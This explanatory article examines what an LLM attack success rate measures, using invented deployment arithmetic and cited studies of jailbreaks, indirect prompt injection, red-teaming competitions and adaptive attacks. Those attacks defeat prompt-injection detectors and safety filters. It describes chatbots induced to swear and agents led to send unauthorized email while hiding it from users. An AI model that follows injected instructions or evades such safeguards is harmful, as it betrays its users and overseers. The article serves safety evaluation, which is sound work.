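# Which deployments an attack success rate describes

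## What an attack success rate is a fraction of

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks on an AI system that work. To calculate it, an evaluator attacks the system many times and divides the number of successes by a total. AI companies run such deliberate attacks, known as red teaming, before they release a model, and researchers cite the rates as evidence that one system is safer than another or that a new defense has helped.

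An attack success rate depends on the total number of attacks as much as on the number that succeed. Each attack targets a system with a particular setup, and a rate measured on one setup can be badly wrong for another. To interpret a rate of 5%, a reader needs to know which attacks it counts and which systems they targeted.

Some red teaming doesn't need a denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that teams often attack a system only to find out what can go wrong, and one successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible. Their criticism, and most of what follows here, concerns cases where people draw conclusions from how high or low an attack success rate is.

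### Models, configurations and deployments

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. People seldom use one on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. Here, a deployment means one such system as someone runs it, a model together with its configuration, users and data. The same model can be used in thousands of deployments.

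The configuration is everything set up around the model. Its best-known part is the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before any user types a word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The configuration also includes any tools the model can use (such as a search engine or a mailbox), any filters on its inputs and outputs, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording of a response is. Two companies can therefore use the same model but run very different systems. An evaluator who attacks a deployment, or a test copy of one, is attacking the model together with its configuration.

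A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. In a mild case from January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not track down a parcel through the delivery firm DPD's chatbot and started experimenting with it instead. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that the chatbot swore at him and criticized DPD on his instructions, and also wrote a poem about how terrible the company was.

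A prompt injection puts instructions in material that the model reads, diverting it from the user's task, so the attacker need not be the user. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan in its message. A recruiter then sent him a message with a job opportunity and a full flan recipe, NDTV reported. According to The Daily Dot, the recruiter's software had scraped the profile and treated the line as a command. Vassilev and colleagues also count instructions typed by the user as prompt injection, and call attacks like the flan example "indirect". Here the term covers only the indirect kind.

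The distinction is directly relevant to the rate. A hidden instruction can reach a chat window with no access to outside material only if the user pastes it in, whereas anyone who has the address can send one to an assistant that reads incoming mail.

### Deciding that an attack worked

Each attack has an attack goal, the specific harmful outcome it is meant to produce. A judge decides whether the response achieved that goal. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or another language model. The decision is easy when the goal is a flan recipe, but harder when it is dangerous advice, because the response may be partial, evasive or wrong.

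Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues work out what the mistakes do to the rate. Write α for the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the evaluator will then report

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates still average 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge errs toward "failure" on the first and toward "success" on the second. Judge errors especially distort low rates. A judge that catches 90% of successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes turns a true rate of 5% into a reported 14%, because nearly all the attacks are failures.

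This happened in an earlier jailbreaking study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite. Its judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake on other models. The prompts can also be flawed, so that a "successful attack" involves no harm. In a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the set's category for political activities, complying would clearly break the relevant policy for only one prompt in ten.

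*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and found that choices about scoring changed the estimates more than the choice of prompts did. The arithmetic below assumes a judge that is always right, so any remaining discrepancy comes from the targets.

### From the targets to a population

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow their central distinction from medicine. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive three years on a new treatment, that is a fact about those patients. A doctor who prescribes the treatment relies on a further claim about patients who were not in the trial. Similarly, an ASR is a fact about the attacks that somebody ran, but people nearly always use it as evidence about more than those attacks.

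Survey statisticians have names for the parts of such a claim. The target population is the set of deployments the claim is meant to cover. The sampling frame is the list from which the evaluator draws targets, and it may miss part of the population. For example, a list of a provider's customers would leave out anyone running a downloaded copy of the model on their own machines. The estimand is the quantity in the population that the evaluator wants to know, and the estimate is the number the test produces. A weight is how much one target counts in an average, for example the number of deployments it stands for.

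The same results can be used to estimate more than one quantity. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice about a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The observed score can be much the same for both, but the uncertainty is larger for the wider universe because the benchmark contains only a selection of its questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider set. The same distinction applies to deployments. An evaluator who tests three email agents may be interested only in those three, or may be using them to represent ten thousand others.

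Most formal work on ASR averages over attack goals. Chouldechova and colleagues define a distribution of harmful requests and ask how often a request drawn from it succeeds. Their notation has a symbol for the target's configuration, which they leave out whenever they consider only one. Putting the deployments back in means taking a second average. For a target population of N deployments, the population rate is

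P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

P is the estimand, and Σ means a sum over all deployments, each labeled by i. An attack on deployment i succeeds with probability pᵢ. The weight wᵢ is that deployment's share of the total, and the weights add up to 1. If all N deployments count equally, each has weight 1/N. Deployments of the same kind can then go into one term, whose weight is that kind's share of the population.

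The probability pᵢ depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method, and that changing any of these can change the rate even if the model doesn't change. The formula is meaningful only if all of these are the same across deployments. The number of attempts an attacker gets per goal must also be the same, since repeated attempts can raise the rate a great deal.

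The weights need their own evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the related point that specifying a mathematical distribution of user inputs does not establish that future interactions will follow it. It recommends that regulators require explicit boundaries for a test's claims, including the interfaces, tools and model versions covered, and evidence connecting the tests to those boundaries.

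### One model, three kinds of deployment

Suppose that developers have deployed one model in three ways. The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

- Plain chat makes up 70% of deployments, and an attack on one succeeds 5% of the time.
- Document readers, which summarize or search files for a user, make up 25%. Attacks on them succeed 30% of the time.
- Email agents, which read a mailbox and can send messages, make up the remaining 5%, and attacks on them succeed 80% of the time.

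The attack goal is the same throughout, to make the system write something its developer has forbidden, and the attacker gets one attempt by whatever route the deployment offers. The population rate is

P = 0.70 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.05 × 80% = 3.5% + 7.5% + 4% = 15%.

If each of 1,000 deployments were attacked once, about 35 attacks would succeed against plain chat, 75 against document readers and 40 against email agents. Email agents make up 5% of the deployments but account for more than a quarter of the successes.

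An evaluator with less information, or less time, might do something simpler and get a very different number.

| What the evaluator does | Result | Question to which this is the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over all deployments, each counting once | 15% | How often does an attack on a randomly chosen deployment succeed? |
| Tests one target of each kind and takes the plain average | 38% | How often does it succeed if each kind counts equally, however rare it is? |
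| Tests only the bare chat | 5% | How often does it succeed against plain chat? |
| Tests only the email agent | 80% | How often does it succeed against an email agent? |

All four results are correct. A company about to install an email agent should look at the 80% and has little use for the 15%. A regulator asking about the model's deployments as a whole should look at the 15%, or at a version that weights the deployments differently, since weighting them equally is itself a choice.

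It is harder to think of anyone who needs the 38%, but an evaluator gets that figure by averaging the results from a varied set of targets. The figure also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the targets. If PDF readers and web-page readers counted as separate kinds, each with a success rate of 30%, the plain average would fall to 36% and the weighted average would stay at 15%, even though the deployments hadn't changed.

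### Too few trials, and trials on the wrong targets

An estimate can miss the population rate because the evaluator ran too few trials or tested targets that do not represent the population. Kaur treats having enough trials (statistical sufficiency) and representative targets (distributional validity) as separate conditions.

An evaluator who has run too few trials can fix this by running more, and the number needed is easy to calculate. If 520 independent attacks all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate under those conditions is below 0.57%. Lower rates take more trials to rule out. Kaur calculates that a system with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a harmful output. For a true rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

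The same holds in the running example when the evaluator draws deployments at random and attacks each one once. With 20 draws, anywhere from zero to six successes would be unremarkable, giving an estimate between 0% and 30%. With 2,000 draws, the estimate will usually fall between about 13% and 17%.

An evaluator who attacks only the bare chat won't get closer to the population rate of 15% by running more attacks, because the estimate converges on the bare chat's rate of 5%. The measured rate will usually lie between about 1% and 9% after 100 attacks, and between about 4.6% and 5.4% after 10,000. The extra 9,900 attacks make the estimate for bare chat more precise, but a careless reader may mistake the narrow error bar for the uncertainty about all deployments.

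Kaur proves that a run of harmless results on prompts from one distribution puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless something is known about how the two are related. The harm could be concentrated in prompts that the test almost never includes but users often send. The same argument applies to targets. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so it remains unknown how far the test prompts are from real attacks.

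Testing on an unrepresentative target is fairly common. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) criticizes evaluations that reach the model through a single access layer that end users do not generally interact with. The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. In the running example, the bare chat is the safest of the three kinds, so testing it alone makes the population look safer than it is. But Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on the company's own chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. In that case, testing only the bare model would make the chat site look less safe than it is.

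## Counting attempts, attack goals or deployments

The 15% in the running example comes from attacking each deployment once. Most evaluators attack more often and then have to decide what to count. Suppose an evaluator has 10 deployments and 5 attack goals, and makes 20 attempts at each goal on each deployment. Of these 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed. The successes fall on only 10 of the 50 deployment-goal pairs, and those 10 pairs involve 6 of the deployments and 4 of the goals.

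| What the evaluator counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Combinations of a deployment and a goal | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Deployments that fell at least once | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Goals achieved on at least one deployment | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Any of these could appear in print as "the attack success rate". The 3% is useful for estimating how many of a thousand similar attempts will do damage. The 60% is closer to what the owners of the ten deployments would want to know about a persistent attacker. More attempts of the same kind would leave the 3% roughly unchanged, but the other three rates could only rise. The last one also rises as the evaluator adds deployments, even if the new ones are no weaker than the old.

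### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues think the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because a published ASR usually measures the share of attack goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked. They ask evaluators to write down a threat model with three parts. The success criterion defines exactly which responses count as harmful for a given request, and the judge only approximates it. The distribution of goals covers which harmful requests matter and how often each one comes up. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge and resources, including whether the attacker developed the attack on the target or on another model.

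An evaluator also needs a rule for deciding whether an attack goal was achieved. For example, the evaluator could allow the attacker one attempt at each goal, or could count a goal as achieved if any of fifty attempts works.

Comparing two attack success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate is a poor way to judge the drugs, however large the trials. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own quantity well. Inaccurate judges and "harmful" prompts that are actually harmless reduce measurement validity.

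The framework usually holds the configuration fixed. One of the ASR definitions that Chouldechova and colleagues catalogue lets it vary, so that an attack succeeds if it works under at least one of the configurations tried. That definition makes sense for an attacker who can choose the configuration, such as someone running a downloaded model. It is a poor guide to a population of deployments whose owners chose their own configurations, because describing that population still requires the weights from the population formula.

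### One try against 392

Their main case is a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own new method and 31% for an established one called GCG. GCG refined each prompt over 500 steps, after which the evaluators drew a single response and judged it. The new method instead varied the model's sampling settings, drawing eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one.

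If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful response on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the 89% as a best-of-392 rate. The 31% is a one-shot rate, so the gap between the two doesn't show which method is better. They suggest it would have been fairer to count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its own 500 intermediate prompts succeeded.

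They also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, changing only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, so the settings mainly affected how much repeated attempts helped.

Repeated attempts alone can account for most of a jailbreak's measured success. Chu and colleagues scored 17 jailbreaks by whether any of about 50 attempts succeeded, and compared them with a baseline in which the model answered each unaltered request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline was 31% and the best jailbreak reached 88%, while most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one response that counted as a success for 83% of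 them. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and some of the requests were harmless. Still, a jailbreak that reaches 60% in 50 attempts may be no better than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

### What K attempts add

The arithmetic of repetition is short. If one attempt on a deployment succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

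1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 10%, ten attempts all fail 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, so they succeed at least once 65% of the time.

This formula gives the correct ten-attempt rate from a measured one-attempt rate only if every deployment is equally vulnerable. The table shows three invented populations, each with a one-attempt rate of 10%.

| Population | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
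| Every deployment has p = 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Half have p = 20%, half have p = 0 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| A tenth always fall, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last population a persistent attacker gains nothing. The weak deployments fall at the first attempt, and the rest would hold out forever. The general version averages over deployments after applying the formula to each one:

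P_K = Σ wᵢ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

For a given one-attempt rate, P_K is highest when all the deployments have the same p. When p varies, the attacker wastes more attempts on deployments that are already compromised or are very hard to compromise.

In the running example, ten attempts break 40% of the plain chats, 97% of the document readers and practically all of the email agents. The average, weighted by each type's share of the population, is 57%. An evaluator who put the overall 15% success rate into the formula would have predicted 80%. The 57% figure still assumes that every plain chat has the same 5% chance of being broken on each attempt. If instead one plain chat in twenty always broke and the others never did, the figure would be 33%.

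A 10% attack success rate could mean that each attempt has a 10% chance of success on every deployment, or that attacks always succeed on a tenth of deployments and never on the rest. A test that attacks each deployment once can't distinguish these cases, however many deployments it includes. That requires at least a second attempt on the same deployments. Both attempts would succeed on 1% of deployments in the first case and 10% in the second.

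This also explains the temperature result. At a low temperature, a model gives much the same response every time, so a request tends to work always or never. At a high temperature, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from no chance of success to a small one. The average success rate hardly changed, but many more requests would succeed if tried enough times.

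Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across deployments. The share of deployments not yet breached after K attempts is then 1/(K + 1), which is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. If every deployment had p = 50%, only about one in 500 would survive 9 attempts. Real curves show the same effect of uneven vulnerability. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier experiments on repeated jailbreaking in which the negative logarithm of the average ASR fell as a power of the number of attempts. Once attacks have achieved most goals, that quantity is close to the share of goals not yet achieved, so under a power law that share shrinks far more slowly than it would if all goals were equally easy.

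*Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts as well established that averaging over unequal success rates produces such curves, but disputes that jailbreaking follows a clean power law. The disagreement matters for extrapolation. Some researchers project from a hundred attempts to a thousand by assuming a particular shape for the spread of success rates, and *Escaping Alignment* assumes a different one. The projection depends mainly on how many goals have a success probability close to zero, and a hundred attempts provide the least information about that number.

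### Fixing the budget

The rate depends on K, so an evaluator has to state K. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) count target calls (individual responses from the target) and define ASR@B as the share of attack goals achieved within B calls. They chose this unit because every attack from the outside has to query the target, and because providers restrict calls through rate limits and account suspensions. An evaluator can also count calls directly, but can only guess at the computing power behind a commercial model.

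In a comparison of 11 attack methods on 200 harmful requests, the ranking depended on how many calls each method could make. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second language model to search for better prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of the requests within 5 calls. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt and tries again, succeeded on 43.5%. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. An evaluator who saw only the 100-call figures would misjudge which method is more dangerous when an attacker's account gets blocked after five calls.

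He and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of ASR against budget, which lets readers look up the ASR at the budget that concerns them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) addresses the same problem by adjusting the score. A success on the first step counts in full, and a later success counts for less the more steps it took. This is useful for ranking attack methods, but it relies on an assumption about how much each extra attempt hinders an attacker. Extra attempts may hardly hinder an attacker with a script and a hundred accounts.

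The number of deployments broken also depends on how the attacker distributes the attempts. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 attempts to use on the population in which every deployment has p = 10%. Sending one to each of 1,000 deployments breaks about 100 of them, while sending ten to each of 100 deployments breaks about 65. Spreading the attempts out breaks more deployments, but concentrating them makes the attacker much more likely to break any particular target. The one-attempt rate describes the risk to a deployment when attempts are spread out, and P_K describes the risk when they are concentrated.

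### Attempts that improve

So far each attempt has been as good as the last, but a real attacker can learn from failures. An attack revised in response to the particular target and its defenses is called an adaptive attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such revision raises the success rate against browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user. They started with prompt injections, most of them found on live websites, and placed each in a test page with a user task and an attack goal. If the original injection failed, one model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. The agent then started the same task afresh, and the process repeated until the attack succeeded or reached 64 attempts.

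They did this for the same 1,024 tasks on seven agents, and counted a task as one success however many attempts it took.

| Target agent | Original injection, one attempt | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
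| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The first column barely predicts the second. Kimi K2 looks like one of the safest agents on the fixed injections but is the easiest to break. GPT-5.5 does better than Claude Sonnet 5 against one attack attempt but much worse against 64.

The K-attempt formula helps to separate the effect of repeating an attack from the effect of improving it. The first attempt against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded on 4.0% of tasks. Eight attempts of that quality could have succeeded on at most 28% of tasks, a limit reached only if all tasks were equally vulnerable. Chen and colleagues report 78.9% after eight attempts, so the revised injections must have been better than the originals.

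How effective a defense appears also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a developer could truthfully advertise very different reductions for the same defense. When Chen and colleagues put a detector in front of the same agent, the attack success rate for the original injections fell by about two thirds, from 4.0% to 1.4%. After eight attempts, the detector reduced the rate by about a quarter, from 78.9% to 60.4%, and after 64 attempts by only a tenth, from 93.6% to 84.2%.

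### When the attackers choose the targets

In all these experiments the evaluator decided how many attempts each target received, but in a public red-teaming competition the entrants decide. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports such competitions by arguing that a security test has to keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to its targets, as real adversaries do. Competitions are very good at finding attacks, but the success rates they produce are harder to interpret.

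The largest so far is the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Zou, Lin and colleagues describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Over four weeks in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules over 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. Zou and colleagues also give an average ASR of 12.7%, which uses user sessions as the denominator. When they count attack goals instead, the rate is 100%, because every model failed at least once on every goal.

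Even the 12.7% average depends on which kinds of attack the entrants chose. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks, delivered through material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. If the average pools all sessions, roughly a third of them must have been indirect. With an even split, the average for the same agents would have been 16.4%.

The attempt-level rate from a competition is an average of the targets' success rates, weighted by each target's share of the attempts. In the running example, if a prize for the most successes drew 60% of attempts to the email agents and 20% to each of the other two kinds, the rate would be 55%. If a prize for beating the hardest target drew 90% of attempts to plain chat and 5% to each of the others, the rate would be 10%. Neither rate reflects the three kinds' shares of the population, which give 15%.

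The Agent Red Teaming challenge divided $171,800 among entrants for total successes, for speed and for being first to break a target, which created competing incentives. Rewarding total successes encouraged entrants to go back to easy targets. OpenAI's o3 model joined late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because entrants had by then worked out what to try.

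*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which used 13 models and had 464 participants. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when the response looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

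The gap between the safest and the weakest model also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of 17. At least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of less than 3. The scenario comparison slightly disadvantages Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had more chances to fail in every scenario because it received about 19,600 attempts, compared with 12,000 for Claude Opus 4.5.

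The choice of targets may not distort this ranking much. The organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each entrant, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 different attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's rate and the number of people attacking it, and the order of the models stayed largely stable throughout. The absolute rates, however, mostly reflect the skills and habits of a few dozen people, because the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

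Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments. They also call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Those conditions favor the attacker, but an average that includes everyone's failed attempts can't be an upper bound on what a persistent attacker achieves. The 13 broken scenarios are better evidence of what such an attacker can do than the 0.5% rate.

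A single success is also weaker evidence than it looks. When the organizers reran some of the winning attacks on the same models, many failed. A recorded success shows that p is above zero for that attack and target, and one rerun does little to narrow down its value.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) tried to find a better unit to count. Their contest simulated an email assistant, and entrants had to write a message that would make it send an unauthorized email. The main phase offered 40 targets, each a different combination of model, defense and way of retrieving the user's mail, and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. Fewer than 1% of the submissions worked from start to finish. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so teams had reason to submit half-formed ideas, and they often practiced on one target before using a working attack on others. Abdelnabi and colleagues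 say that the attack success rate therefore "conflates difficulty with development effort".

Their alternative is the team success rate, the share of teams attempting a target that eventually broke it. Each team counts once per target, so a team that sends 5,000 messages has no more influence than one that sends 50. In the most complex task, the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of teams on that task got past a text classifier, 32% a language model acting as judge, and 17% all the defenses combined. These rates are far higher than the attempt-level rate of under 1%. The teams still chose which targets to attempt, but Abdelnabi and colleagues found a similar ranking of defenses among teams that had broken several targets.

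They also counted how many submissions a team made before its first success. The average was 89 against the text classifier, 159 against a detector that monitors the model's internal activity, and 506 against the language-model judge. The counts varied widely. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the mean, so a typical team probably needed far fewer attempts than the average.

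These averages leave out every team that gave up, which makes the stronger defenses look easier to beat than they were. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) suggests addressing this by measuring the time to first success under a limited budget, using the methods medical researchers use for survival times. The analysis can then include a team that stopped after 300 failures, as evidence that 300 attempts were not enough. However, the standard methods assume that teams that stopped would have done about as well as those that continued, and teams often stop because they are making no progress.

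## Deciding which deployments the rate should describe

The weights in the population formula, P = Σ wᵢpᵢ, depend on how the rate will be used. An insurer and a security team with time for only one fix could need different numbers from the same test results.

### Six answers for one population

In the running example, 70% of deployments are plain chat, where attacks succeed 5% of the time; 25% are document readers, where they succeed 30% of the time; and 5% are email agents, where they succeed 80% of the time. All of the answers below come from these invented figures and a few more.

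| What the answer describes | Value | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any deployment can fall | Yes | Whether to give every deployment the same password |
| The weakest kind of deployment | 80% | Whether to promise every customer a maximum rate |
| The average deployment | 15% | How many customers would need help after one attack on each |
| The average weighted by use | 30% | Whether a typical session is safe enough |
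| The average weighted by possible damage | 41% | How much to spend on defenses or insurance |
| The deployments an attacker would choose | 5% to 80% | How to prepare for a particular attacker |

In a large population, at least one deployment can nearly always fall. If each of 1,000 deployments had a 1% chance of falling to an attack, the chance that all of them held would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Whether any deployment can fall matters when one breach is enough to do the damage, as with a shared password, or when an attack can spread. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an email assistant both reads and sends messages, so an injected instruction could travel from user to user like a computer worm.

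The rate for the weakest kind of deployment covers only email agents. That 80% is still an average, and some email agents are presumably weaker than others, so a provider that promises every customer a maximum rate can keep that promise only if the rate for its weakest single deployment is within the maximum.

Weighting by use requires usage shares. Suppose that 40% of sessions take place in plain chat, 40% in document readers and 20% in email agents, which run all day. The rate becomes

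0.40 × 5% + 0.40 × 30% + 0.20 × 80% = 2% + 12% + 16% = 30%.

This is double the average over deployments, because people use the vulnerable kinds more. An evaluator who counted messages or hours instead of sessions might get yet another rate.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the expected harm from each route of attack as the yearly number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. Suppose a successful attack costs $100 on plain chat, $200 on a document reader and $1,600 on an email agent. One attack on each of 1,000 deployments would then cost $200,000 if every attack worked. The expected loss is $82,500, or 41% of that, and email agents account for $64,000 of it. An insurer would probably prefer the dollar figure to the percentage. Both figures assume that every deployment faces the same number of attacks, which isn't true of real deployments.

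The rate an attacker would achieve depends on what the attacker wants and can find out. Someone who wants to break into one company that uses only plain chat succeeds 5% of the time. Someone who wants as many successes as possible and can recognize email agents perfectly succeeds 80% of the time. Most attackers would fall in between. For example, an attacker might rely on a sign that appears in 90% of email agents and 10% of other deployments. Among 1,000 deployments, this attacker would select 45 email agents, 70 plain chats and 25 document readers, and attacks on those 140 would succeed 34% of the time.

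Choosing a different estimand can reverse a decision. Suppose the security team can either block every attack on document readers or halve the success rate of attacks on email agents.

| Estimand | Now | Document readers fixed | Email agents improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest kind | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Average deployment | 15% | 7.5% | 13% |
| Weighted by use | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Weighted by damage | 41% | 34% | 25% |

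A team that cares about the number of breaches should fix the document readers. If it cares about the cost of breaches, or about its worst-off customers, it should work on the email agents.

### Why security researchers ask for the worst case

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle and generally call a scheme secure only if no attacker with a stated amount of computing power can break it.

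Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, inherited this outlook. Its best-known subject is the adversarial example, such as a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) tells evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how a defense works. It lets the defender keep a secret only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

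Random testing is a poor substitute for an attacker. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion, but someone deliberately looking for that failure may find it much sooner.

None of this settles which deployments to count. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what an attacker knows about a system, and the search for the worst case concerns which attack the evaluator uses. One of the standard definitions of robustness that Carlini and colleagues give actually contains an average. For each picture in a distribution of natural pictures, it takes the worst small change an attacker could make, and then averages over the pictures. The same construction works for deployments:

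P* = Σ wᵢ maxₐ pᵢ(a).

Here pᵢ(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds on deployment i, and maxₐ selects the strongest attack the threat model allows against that deployment. An evaluator can therefore follow the worst-case tradition in choosing attacks and still average over deployments. Reporting only the weakest deployment is a separate choice that needs its own justification.

The tradition owes much of its authority to papers that broke other researchers' defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but had no mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on hiding the gradient, the signal that standard attacks follow toward a wrong answer. The paper's new attacks got around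 six of these completely and one partially.

Athalye and colleagues included nearly every defense that met their description, so seven out of nine is a true share of a clearly defined population. But that population is small and covers one conference in one year.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose defenses differently in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They wanted defenses from ICLR or two similar conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, that each illustrated a different idea. If two shared an idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they took only one. They got around all 13 defenses they attacked, although almost all of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks. They say they did not choose which results to present based on how the attacks turned out.

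Tramèr and colleagues' rule suits a paper that teaches people how to attack defenses. It works less well for estimating a share, because an idea that appeared in one paper counts as much as one that appeared in twenty. They don't claim such a share. They argue that the original evaluations were too weak to support the claims, but not that the techniques behind the broken defenses are worthless.

### Twelve defenses for language models

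By 2025 much of this had happened again with language models. Developers were testing defenses against fixed lists of old attacks and reporting attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 of these defenses with methods that adapt to each one. They chose the 12 to cover a wide range of techniques, which they sort into four kinds.

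| Kind of defense | Defenses | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success of 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Success above 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
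| A secret the attacker supposedly lacks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, 95% success on MELON |

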